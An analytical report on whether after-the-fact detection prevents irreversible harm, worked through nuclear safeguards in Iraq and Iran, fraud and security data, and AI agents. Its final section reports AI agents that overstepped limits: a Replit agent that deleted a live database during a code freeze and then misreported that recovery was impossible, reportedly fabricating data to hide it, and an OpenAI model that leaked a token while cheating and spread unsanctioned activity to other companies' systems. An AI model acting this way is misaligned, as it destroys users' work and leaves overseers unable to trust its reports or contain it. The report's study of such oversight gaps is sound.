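The interval between visits would have mattered a great deal. The table assumes that Iraq took the fuel in mid-November, right after the inspection, and that the next visit would have revealed the loss.

| Next inspection | L | Time left before the planned metal | Time left before Albright's dates for a device |
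|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 1990 | 1 month | about 4 months | about 6 to 12 months |
| Mid-May 1991 | 6 months | none | about 1 to 7 months |

With a six-month interval, inspectors would have found the fuel missing about a month after Iraq had planned to finish the metal. Governments would still have had some time to respond, but only because Iraq was behind schedule. In most years, one to seven months would not have been enough for the Board and the Security Council to act. In the winter of 1990–91, the response time R could have been days, because a large coalition was already preparing to fight Iraq over Kuwait.

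### Why the plan failed

Iraq was several months behind schedule by January 1991, probably partly because of its trouble with enrichment. The electromagnetic separators at its main plant broke down throughout 1990, and that programme had made virtually no high-enriched uranium. Its centrifuge group had obtained enough parts for research but was still a few years from running a production plant. Iraq had also not finished designing the bomb.

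Accounts differ on how close Iraq came to building a device. American intelligence estimated at the time that Iraq could build one in six months to a year if it had high-enriched uranium. Albright thinks Iraq was unlikely to finish before the summer of 1991 and might have needed until the end of the year. He adds that a missile warhead would have taken significantly longer. The Middle East Policy Council's article is inconsistent about how far the diversion went. Its main account describes an intention to divert the fuel, while its chronology refers to a programme "using diverted reactor fuel".

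Even on Albright's earlier date, Iraq would have needed about seven months after the November inspection to build a device. The IAEA assumes that converting fresh fuel takes one to three weeks and converting irradiated fuel takes one to three months. Iraq's slowness supports the argument for longer timeliness goals on the grounds that most states are unprepared. But Albright judged that if Iraq had made all the other components first, it could have finished a weapon within a few weeks of receiving enough uranium. Iraq was slow because its leaders gave the order before the preparations were complete, and another government could avoid that mistake.

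The coalition's bombing stopped the effort, although the coalition had gone to war over Kuwait and did not know about the order. Iraq is suspected of continuing parts of the programme after the war, until inspectors stopped it in May 1991. Iraq denies this.

The outside world learned of the plan only after Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country in August 1995. Iraq then gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. L was therefore five years for the plan itself, while H was at most about 16 months by Albright's estimate. Without the war, an inspection that found the fuel gone would have been the most likely way for governments to learn of the diversion in time.

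### What the IAEA's records did in Iraq

Governments knew from the IAEA's records that Iraq held uranium it could use in a bomb. This is presumably one reason American analysts were already estimating how fast Iraq could build one.

The records were useful again after the war. On April 19, 1991, Iraq declared to the United Nations that it had no prohibited nuclear material. Eight days later it admitted to the material in the IAEA's records. A government can hardly deny owning fuel that inspectors have counted and measured. But for years Iraq continued to deny everything the inspectors had never seen. After the war, aerial photographs of Tuwaitha showed the IAEA many buildings that its inspectors had never entered.

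### Iran: the day the inspections stopped

Iraq planned to act between two inspections. In Iran, inspections of the most sensitive material stopped altogether.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because of unanswered questions about undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The IAEA stopped its verification work at once, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

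| Date | Event | Time since June 13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July 30, 2025 | The IAEA tells Iran that verification is overdue | 47 days |
| November 12, 2025 | The IAEA reports that it has lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites | 5 months |
| February 6, 2026 | The IAEA tells Iran that it has seen vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels | 8 months |
| February 28, 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the IAEA stops all verification | 8.5 months |
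| September 9, 2026 | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council | 15 months |
| November 13, 2026 | The IAEA still cannot rule out diversion | 17 months |

In its letter of July 30, when inspectors could not get in, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal and concluded that verification of Iran's high-enriched uranium was overdue (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Counted from June 13, the month had ended on July 13, 17 days before the letter.

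Everyone already knew that the inspectors had left, so the letter revealed nothing new. But the timeliness goal set a fixed date after which a lack of access counted as a failure of verification, whatever the reason for it. The IAEA only had to point out how long it had gone without checking, without showing that Iran had moved any uranium or intended to.

### How much uranium is out of sight

The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, in the form of uranium hexafluoride gas. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's reports and from how its plants had been running.

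At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235. One SQ of high-enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran had between ten and eleven SQs. This is an upper figure, because "up to 60%" means that some of the material may be less enriched. According to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and the Jewish world, the IAEA estimates that the stock could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

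Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched up to 20%. If all of it were enriched to 20%, the threshold for high-enriched uranium, it would add almost 37 kg of uranium-235, or another one and a half SQs. Roughly 8,400 kg more was enriched up to 5% and contained up to about 350 kg of uranium-235, which is between four and five SQs of low-enriched uranium. The timeliness goal for that material is one year, and by June 2026 the IAEA had missed it as well.

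The most enriched part of the stock is small enough to move easily. The 440.9 kg of uranium would weigh about 650 kg as gas, not counting containers, and one SQ of that gas would weigh about 62 kg.

### Losing continuity of knowledge

Inspectors can rely on an old measurement only while they have continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken chain of seals and camera records. If the chain breaks, they can no longer assume that the inventory is unchanged since the measurement.

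In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the material at the bombed sites. By February 2026, it could not give "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). It could only repeat its estimate for June 13, 2025.

The loss was not yet complete, because between August 2025 and February 2026 inspectors made at least one visit to every undamaged facility that held nuclear material and could check the stocks there again. The attacks that began on February 28 ended this work. Rosemary DiCarlo, the United Nations' head of political affairs, reported in *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-Proliferation* (2026) that the IAEA had now lost continuity of knowledge across all of Iran's declared facilities.

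Access has barely improved since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Later that month, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Iran allowed no further inspections until September, when inspectors returned to Bushehr.

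In its report of November 13, 2026, the IAEA said it was still "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency suggested that Iran begin with "incremental steps" to allow inspectors to return. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency also did not know where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. The plant's first inspection was by then 17 months late.

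### What can be seen from outside

Without access, the IAEA has had to rely largely on commercial satellite images. According to Israel National News, Grossi told a Swiss newspaper in October 2025 that most of the 60% material was still at Isfahan and Fordow, with some at Natanz. He put the stock at about 400 kg. He also told the Associated Press that Iran had not resumed enrichment, but that the IAEA had noticed activity near where the uranium was stored.

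The difference between 440.9 kg and 400 kg may only reflect rounding or an allowance for bomb damage. But 41 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is almost exactly one SQ, so an estimate this rough cannot show whether enough uranium for a weapon is missing.

By February 2026 the IAEA had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The vehicles could have been there to make repairs, protect the uranium from another attack or move it to a secret plant. Satellite images can't show what is inside a vehicle. The IAEA asked to inspect the tunnels as soon as possible. Iran replied that the site had been the target of illegal attacks and that normal safeguards were "untenable".

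### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran blames the halt in inspections on the attacks and the threat of more. In November 2026 it told IAEA member states that it had no guarantee that inspection findings would not be used for new strikes, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported. The United States sits on the IAEA's Board and would see the findings. Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

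The fear is plausible, because the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026 and an accurate inspection report would reveal which uranium had survived and where it was. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but it told Iran that cooperation under the safeguards agreement could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out, and accuse Iran of stonewalling.

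Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence for or against a secret weapons effort. A government would keep inspectors out whether it was making a weapon or hiding its uranium from bombers, and it could give the same explanation in both cases.

### How long Iran would have needed

H depends on what equipment Iran still has. According to the IAEA, a fully prepared state needs one to three weeks to turn a compound of high-enriched uranium into metal components. Iran might first want to enrich the uranium from 60% to 90%, which takes little work and would allow a smaller bomb.

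1. One SQ at 90% enrichment is 27.8 kg of uranium. If the leftover uranium is 20% enriched, making it takes 48.6 kg of the 60% material and leaves 20.8 kg.
2. The effort, in separative work units, is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in. The value of a kilogram at enrichment x is (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x)), which gives 1.76 at 90%, 0.83 at 20% and 0.08 at 60%.
3. The total is 27.8 × 1.76 + 20.8 × 0.83 − 48.6 × 0.08, or about 62 units. Starting from natural uranium takes about 5,400, so Iran has already done almost 99% of the work.
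4. A hidden plant with 1,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, at 0.9 units a year each, would need about 25 days.

Adding one to three weeks for conversion brings the total to 32 to 46 days. If Iran had removed the uranium on June 13, 2025, and had all the necessary plants ready, it could have finished the components for one bomb between July 15 and July 29, before the IAEA sent its letter on July 30.

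The bombing makes this scenario much less likely. It destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and hit the plant where Iran converted uranium. If Iran has to rebuild, H could be many months or years. But the IAEA cannot rule out a hidden plant. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it does not know how many Iran has.

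| Time | Estimate for Iran | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| L | More than 17 months | Iran moved uranium in June 2025, and nobody has confirmed it |
| R | More than 15 months | Counted from the letter of July 30, 2025, with access still blocked in November 2026 |
| H | About 5 to 7 weeks, or much longer | The short figure needs working enrichment and conversion plants |

If Iran had no working plants, the long gap in inspections may have done no irreversible harm. But governments cannot base that conclusion on safeguards, because the inspectors have not seen the uranium or the new enrichment plant.

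### A warning without an answer

The day before the bombing, the Board formally found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, so it had grounds to act without proof of diversion. The Board gave Iran more time at its meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 instead of reporting it to the Security Council at once, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government's joint statement with the United States, France and Germany.

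The Board finally made the report in September 2026, with 23 members voting for it and China, Russia and Niger voting against, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but inspectors were still waiting for it a month later.

Other governments responded with sanctions and force. The United Nations resolutions restored by snapback require Iran to suspend enrichment under IAEA verification, but the IAEA could not verify this without access. In Iraq, bombing stopped a plan that inspectors had not detected. In Iran, bombing destroyed plants that could have enriched the uranium further, but it also ended the inspections that would have shown where the uranium was.

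### What new measurements could settle

To restore its knowledge, the IAEA wants Iran to report what happened to the uranium and then let inspectors check the report. They would have to find the containers, weigh them and measure how enriched the contents are. If Iran has spread the material over several sites, the inspectors would also need to seal each part as they measured it or visit all the sites at about the same time. Otherwise Iran could show them the same containers twice.

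The records from before June 2025 would then matter again, as they did in Iraq in April 1991. Iran could not plausibly declare a stock of 300 kg without explaining what happened to the other 140 kg. Without the old figure, inspectors would have nothing to compare with the new one.

If inspectors found all 440.9 kg at the original enrichment, they could conclude that Iran had not used any of it in a weapon, however long the gap had been. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret, because bombs may have burst some containers or buried them under rubble, and inspectors would have to tell such losses apart from a diversion. Even a complete count would cover only the declared stock. It would not show how many centrifuges Iran has built since 2021 or whether it has enriched other uranium in secret.

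## The general rule and its limits

The IAEA had accurate records of the uranium in both Iraq and Iran, but such records protect people only if someone can still act on them. The simplest rule is L < H, where L is the time it takes to detect an act and H is the time until its harm becomes irreversible. Meeting this rule is necessary but not sufficient, because someone must also respond in time to prevent the harm.

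A hijacking in February 2014 shows why. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes how the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had taken over the plane and was heading for Geneva. The authorities therefore knew while the plane was still in the air. But the Swiss Air Force did not operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays, and the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort.

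A response can also take longer than detection. Farhang and Grossklags cite a database entry on a break-in that began in 2000 at the Canadian telecoms company Nortel. The company took four years to discover the break-in and about six more to contain it.

The fuller rule is therefore L + R < H. If nobody ever detects the act, L is infinite, and if no response ever works, R is infinite. In either case the inequality does not hold, however good the records are.

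### Schwartau's rule in computer security

The computer security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a closely related rule in 1999. Under his rule, a network is secure if its protection holds for longer than the defenders need to detect and react to an attack. In an article for Times Higher Education, he recalls working it out with a colleague.

Schwartau's main example is a jewelry store. Breaking the window takes no time, so the protection time is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, and the robbers assume the police need two minutes to arrive. The robbers therefore have 121 seconds, which he calls the exposure time, to steal what they can.

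Protection time differs from H because it ends when the attacker succeeds, while H ends when nobody can undo the harm. If the police catch the robbers a street away with the jewels, the store's protection has failed but the owner has lost little. If the robbers had instead copied customer records and sent them abroad, the police could not undo the harm, so the two times would be almost equal.

Car engineers use a similar rule for faults, where there is no opponent. The safety standard ISO 26262 defines a fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault in a car's electronics to a possible hazardous event. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* that the car's safety mechanisms must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

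### From fixed times to a probability

L, R and H all vary. L depends on when the next inspection falls and whether it reveals anything, R on who is on duty or in office, and H on how well the other side has prepared. In practice, the rule therefore depends on how likely L + R is to be less than H, written Pr(L + R < H). How high this probability should be is a policy choice that depends on how bad the harm would be.

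Since the 1970s, security engineers have estimated the probability that a site's security system will respond in time to interrupt an intruder. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented a method for doing this that was simple enough to run on a hand-held programmable calculator. A later computer version, Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, also let analysts vary the inputs to see which ones affected the result most.

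Comparing averages can give the wrong answer. Farhang and Grossklags found exact discovery times for 150 hacking and malware incidents in a public database. Discovery took 198 days on average, but defenders discovered 23% of the attacks within 20 days. Suppose the attackers had needed 30 days to succeed and the defenders 10 days to respond. Judging by the average, the defenders would have been too late, yet they would have been in time for 23% of these attacks. The true share would be lower, because the database leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered.

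The same data suggest that attackers usually steal data before victims notice, but only four incidents had exact figures for both the theft and its discovery, too few to establish a general rate. In those four, the thieves first took data after 2 days, 7 days, 2 weeks and 2 months, and the victims noticed after 15 days, 10 days, a month and a year, respectively.

Long delays tend to occur together. Ambiguous evidence takes longer to recognize and to argue over, and a government that blocks inspectors can lengthen both L and R. An analyst who treats the two as independent will underestimate the chance of a very late response.

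### Working the nuclear numbers

The time available for detection is H − R. If this is zero or less, even instant detection is too late. If it is shorter than the interval T between inspections and the diversion starts at a random moment, the chance of stopping it is

Pr(L + R < H) = p × (H − R)/T

where p is the chance that an inspection reveals the diversion. If H − R is longer than T, inspectors get more than one chance, and the probability of missing the diversion shrinks with each visit.

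With H set to a conversion time of 10 days for metal, monthly inspections and p = 0.9, governments that could respond instantly would stop only 30% of diversions that began at a random moment, and none that began just after an announced inspection. If they needed 14 days to respond, they would always be too late.

Two weeks is an optimistic estimate of R, since even Libya's case took about two months to reach the Security Council.

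Inspectors have a much better chance of detecting diversion in time with irradiated fuel, because it takes one to three months to convert. The table assumes a detection probability of p = 0.9 at each inspection, independent of the others.

| Material | H | Time between inspections | R | Chance of stopping a diversion begun at random | Chance if it begins just after an announced inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
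| Metal | 10 days | 30 days | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Metal | 10 days | 30 days | 14 days | 0% | 0% |
| Irradiated fuel | 90 days | 30 days | 14 days | 99.5% | 99% |
| Irradiated fuel | 90 days | 90 days | 14 days | 76% | 0% |
| Irradiated fuel | 90 days | 365 days | 14 days | 19% | 0% |
| Irradiated fuel | 30 days | 90 days | 14 days | 16% | 0% |

Monthly inspections and a two-week response are useless for metal but almost always enough for irradiated fuel that takes 90 days to convert. The IAEA's three-month goal for this fuel gives good odds of timely detection only if the state cannot schedule its diversion around inspections. Under the one-year goal that applies after a broader conclusion, inspections alone would usually fail to detect diversion in time.

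### Four ways to satisfy the rule

An organization that fails the test can shorten L, shorten R, lengthen H or look for an earlier step. To compare these options, suppose a state can convert plutonium oxide in 21 days, governments need 14 days to respond, and inspectors visit every 30 days, with a probability p = 0.9 of detecting a diversion at each visit. Inspectors then have to detect the diversion within seven days. Their chance of doing so is 21% if the diversion starts at a random time and zero if it starts just after a visit.

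**Shortening L** is the most familiar option. With daily checks, six would fall before the deadline even if the state began just after one of them, so inspectors would almost certainly be in time as long as each check's chance of success was independent of the others. According to NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program’s Entry Into Dangerous New Territory*, Brewer, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed daily visits to Iran's enrichment sites and a return to online enrichment monitors before the bombing of Iran in 2025. Inspectors were then visiting about once a week, while some experts thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about ten days. If Iran had started just after a weekly visit, the next one would have left three days to respond, while daily visits would have left nine.

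Faster detection cannot help when R alone is longer than H. This is true for metal in the table and for Wohlstetter's state that is within hours of a bomb.

Shortening R from 14 days to two would raise the chance in the plutonium oxide case from 21% to 57% for a random start. The chance would still be zero for a start just after a visit, because the next visit would come on day 30. Brewer wanted the United States to shorten its military response times. Schwartau similarly advises company managers to agree in advance how an administrator will react to each kind of attack, so that the administrator can act first and call them afterwards. He had seen companies come to a virtual halt during an attack because they had no such policy.

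False alarms limit how far governments can rely on automatic responses. If each monthly inspection has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Governments that bombed or imposed sanctions after every alarm would soon punish a state that had done nothing wrong. An automatic response is safer if people can easily reverse it, for example by reopening a sealed storeroom or unfreezing a bank account.

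**Lengthening H** means making the harmful act slower or easier to undo. If the plutonium in the example stayed in spent fuel that took 90 days to convert, the chance of stopping its diversion would rise to 99%, even if the diversion began just after a visit. The limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock had a similar purpose.

For actions on a computer, H depends on whether anyone can restore the previous state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of AI agents' actions, lists three requirements for exact restoration.

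1. Somebody has recorded the previous state in full.
2. The person or system responsible can already write it back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may meet only the first requirement. It can show which confidential file an agent emailed to a customer, but it can't undo the disclosure.

Restoring the old state can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent changed a file and someone else then edited it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's change and the other person's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work may be at risk.

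Whether harm is irreversible can therefore depend on cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, classifies an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. Few researchers have built tools for undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had ways to undo outside effects such as payments.

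**Looking for an earlier step** gives inspectors more time. Suppose the state in the plutonium example spends 60 days preparing before it diverts anything. The components are then ready 81 days after preparations begin, and inspectors have 67 days to notice something. If each monthly visit has a 20% chance of revealing the preparations, two visits give a 36% chance of a timely warning when the state starts just after an inspection, compared with zero if inspectors look only for the diversion.

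According to the IAEA, a state may also begin hiding a diversion before it removes any material, for example by tampering with cameras or obstructing inspectors. The IAEA's 2001 glossary already counted a refusal of access as an anomaly, so inspectors could ask questions before any plutonium was found missing.

But early evidence is more ambiguous. A locked door may have an innocent explanation, and governments may spend longer arguing about it than about missing plutonium. An earlier warning therefore gains less time than it seems to if it also lengthens R.

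### Deterrence and repeated acts

Records that fail the rule can still deter. An accountant who expects an audit next year may decide not to steal today, even if the auditors could never recover the money. In a simple model, a person refrains if the chance of eventual exposure times the loss from punishment is greater than the gain. Someone who could steal $5,000 but would then have an 80% chance of losing a career worth $200,000 to them faces an expected loss of $160,000, which far exceeds the gain.

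Detection after the fact deters someone only if they can still be punished when the act is discovered, and if they care about that punishment beforehand. A thief who plans to leave the country may not care. A government may expect a finished weapon to protect it from punishment.

Evidence on fraud shows that the prospect of detection does not deter everyone. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Only 11% of the cases involved no attempt at concealment, so most of the culprits apparently worried about detection and committed fraud anyway. The study covers only frauds that took place, so it cannot show how many people the risk of detection deterred. It also finds that organizations with anti-fraud controls have lower losses and detect fraud sooner, but this is a correlation and may partly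 reflect better management.

Late detection can also prevent someone from repeating an act. If a clerk steals $100 a week, an audit after six months cannot prevent the first 26 thefts, but it can prevent the rest. The rule still applies if H is the time until the total loss becomes unacceptable. A company that could tolerate losing $5,000 would have 50 weeks to detect and stop the thefts. The same reasoning applies to protracted diversion.

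### Harm that grows gradually

The rule treats harm as all or nothing, which suits a nuclear weapon better than a fraud. Suppose that harm instead grows at a steady rate v until somebody stops it. The damage is then

damage = v × (L + R)

up to the most the act could ever cause. In this case, a late response still prevents whatever harm has not yet happened.

ACFE puts the typical rate of loss at $9,400 a month. At that rate, a five-year fraud costs $564,000. Stopping it after one year would prevent 80% of that loss, and stopping it after three years would prevent 40%.

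ACFE's figures by duration are broadly consistent with a straight line at first.

| How long the fraud lasted | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

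Dividing each loss by the middle of its time range gives about $8,000 to $11,000 a month for frauds lasting between seven months and four years, and more for those lasting four to five years. But the longer frauds differ from the shorter ones in more than duration. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $20,700 a month, compared with eight months and $6,300 for ordinary employees. A company therefore cannot use the table to calculate exactly how much it would save by catching a particular fraud sooner.

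A company can still set a deadline for detecting gradual harm by deciding how much it is willing to lose. If the limit is $50,000, it has a little over five months to detect a fraud that causes losses at the typical rate. It has about five weeks for fraudulent financial statements, which cost a median of $41,700 a month, and more than two years for false expense claims, which cost $1,900 a month. An annual audit could therefore be soon enough to catch false expense claims but far too late for fraudulent financial statements.

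### When H is unknown

People often have no good estimate of H. Even car engineers, who can create a fault deliberately and time what follows, have trouble deciding when the danger begins. Jones and colleagues report that engineers commonly rely on subjective judgement, and propose scoring the hazard from 0 to 100 using factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers would choose a threshold for each situation, measure how long the car takes to cross it, and use the shortest time as the limit.

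Using the shortest plausible H is a reasonable precaution where the harm would be severe, and Cochran recommends it for the IAEA's timeliness goals. But it may lead people to pay for far more checks than they need.

Schwartau instead assumes that nobody knows how long a network's defences will hold, so he sets the protection time to zero and measures only detection and reaction. In his example, software detects an attack in 10 seconds, the alert takes two minutes to reach a person, that person needs five minutes to reach a computer, and the repair takes two more. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Managers can then ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time, instead of asking vaguely how secure the network is. The company's own staff may be able to answer this more specific question, although the answer does not give H.

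### An opponent's choice of path

An opponent can choose the act, the target and the moment, so a high average chance of stopping intruders offers little protection if one path is almost unguarded. Sandia National Laboratories' model calculates the chance of stopping an intruder along one path at a time, so analysts must examine every path or use a broader model to find the most vulnerable ones.

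A path with a longer H can be more dangerous than one with a shorter H. Suppose governments can respond in a week and an inspection has a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Plutonium oxide, which takes 21 days to convert, is inspected monthly, and spent fuel, which takes 90 days, is inspected yearly. If the diversion starts at a random time between inspections, governments have a 42% chance of stopping it in time for the oxide but only a 20% chance for the spent fuel. A state that already had a hidden reprocessing plant would therefore be less likely to be stopped if it diverted spent fuel.

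Against an opponent, the relevant probability is therefore the lowest across the paths and starting times the opponent could choose. Accidental faults are not timed to avoid inspections, so for them it can make sense to weight each path by how often it occurs.

### What it means for detection to be enough

After-the-fact detection gives enough protection against a particular act when someone can detect the act and stop or undo it before the harm becomes irreversible. The probability of doing so must be high enough given the severity of the harm. Records that fail this test may still be useful for other purposes.

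Records can establish blame long after the harm if they identify who acted and nobody has been able to alter them. They can also help people learn if they show how the act succeeded. The IAEA, for example, sought wider inspection rights after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

An organization may have good reason to keep records for blame, learning or deterrence, but none of these purposes makes L + R shorter.

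## How fast AI agents can do harm and how fast people notice

An AI agent can delete a file or send a payment in less time than a person needs to read the log entry about it. For such actions, the time to irreversible harm (H) may be only seconds, while other mistakes stay reversible for days or months.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough measure of how often AI agents take actions that can't be undone. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

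This share is small, but agents make a very large number of calls. If calls are independent, a typical agent that makes 100 of them has a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. A firm whose agents make 100,000 calls a day can expect about 800 irreversible actions. Most of these would be harmless, such as sending an ordinary reply to a customer.

The figure is approximate because Claude itself classified the calls and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. Some of the calls were probably tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of the work, so the figure may well be higher in sales or customer service.

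The study also treats each action as either reversible or irreversible, yet the 99.2% it counts as reversible must include many that somebody could undo today but not next month.

A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. If irreversible actions had human involvement at the overall rate, more than 2,000 of the roughly 8,000 in the sample would have had no visible human involvement. But customers may watch risky actions more closely, and some may have reviewed the results later, out of Anthropic's view.

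### Seconds: deletions, leaks and trades

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, 2025). It then told him he could not restore an earlier version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered his data (Vanlightly, *Remediation*).

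Lemkin complained publicly on July 18, according to SFist (2025). On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

If no copy of the data had existed, the deletion would have been irreversible within seconds. Replit had a copy, so H was as long as Replit kept it. The agent's false statement could have shortened that time, because a more trusting user might have given up on data that was still recoverable. Lemkin also said that the agent had fabricated reports and user data to hide what it had done. The agent's account was therefore poor evidence of the damage and of how long he had to repair it, much as a state's own reports are poor evidence that it has diverted no nuclear material.

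A few days after the Replit deletion, Vanlightly came across another case from that summer, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a man who was just trying it out.

Backups cannot undo a leak. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had made a researcher's GitHub token public while trying to cheat at proving a theorem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). GitHub is a site where programmers store code, and a token works like a password for it. Strangers can copy a token as soon as it is public. The owner can revoke it to prevent further use, but cannot undo what a stranger has already done with it.

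Trades can become final almost as quickly. On August 1, 2012, long before today's AI agents, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended stock orders in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. According to a 2013 order by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error before the market opened, but staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

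### Hours to weeks: orders and problems that spread

A buyer can usually cancel an order until the supplier acts on it. Suppose an agent orders the wrong parts at 9 a.m. and the supplier ships them at 5 p.m. A phone call at noon may cancel the order. By the next morning the buyer has to arrange a return, and the supplier may refuse to take back custom-made parts. Contracts can leave less time, because a company may be bound as soon as the other side accepts its offer.

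Errors can also spread. A wrong price in one file does little damage until other agents copy it into invoices and customers pay them. Correcting the error takes a moment at first, but after a week somebody also has to find and correct every affected invoice.

OpenAI had a more serious case of spreading in 2026. Its agents began unsanctioned activity on May 8, and the first response listed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) came on July 4, after an outage, so the detection lag (L) was up to 57 days. Fortune (2026) reported that the models eventually hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. While the activity was confined to its own systems, OpenAI could have ended it and cleaned up by itself. Once the activity had reached other companies, OpenAI needed their help even to establish what had happened.

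### Months: lost skills and small decisions

A company that gives its bookkeeping to agents can take the work back as long as it employs people who know how to do it. If those people leave or fall out of practice, the company may find after a year that it can't switch the agents off without stopping its payments, and the log won't show when this became true.

The evidence for this kind of harm consists of trends in which people hand over more of the work. Anthropic found that people writing software with an agent made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In its autonomy study, the company also found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

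Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have had less to correct, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that they were losing the ability to step in. The time people take to lose an unused skill probably varies a great deal between jobs, and "months" is only a rough estimate.

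Small decisions can add up in a similar way. A purchasing agent might choose the same supplier 300 times, each time for a sensible reason, until the company's other suppliers have closed their accounts or gone out of business. A reviewer who checked the orders one by one would approve them all. OpenAI says that when models work for hours, days or weeks, checking individual actions is no longer enough to show where the whole sequence is heading. Protracted diversion poses the same problem in nuclear safeguards.

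### How soon people look

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so a user who reads the request can stop a mistake before it happens. A user who turns approval off finds out about a mistake only by watching the agent work or checking afterwards.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Someone who looks only when the agent stops will usually see a mistake within a minute, but occasionally not for 45 minutes.

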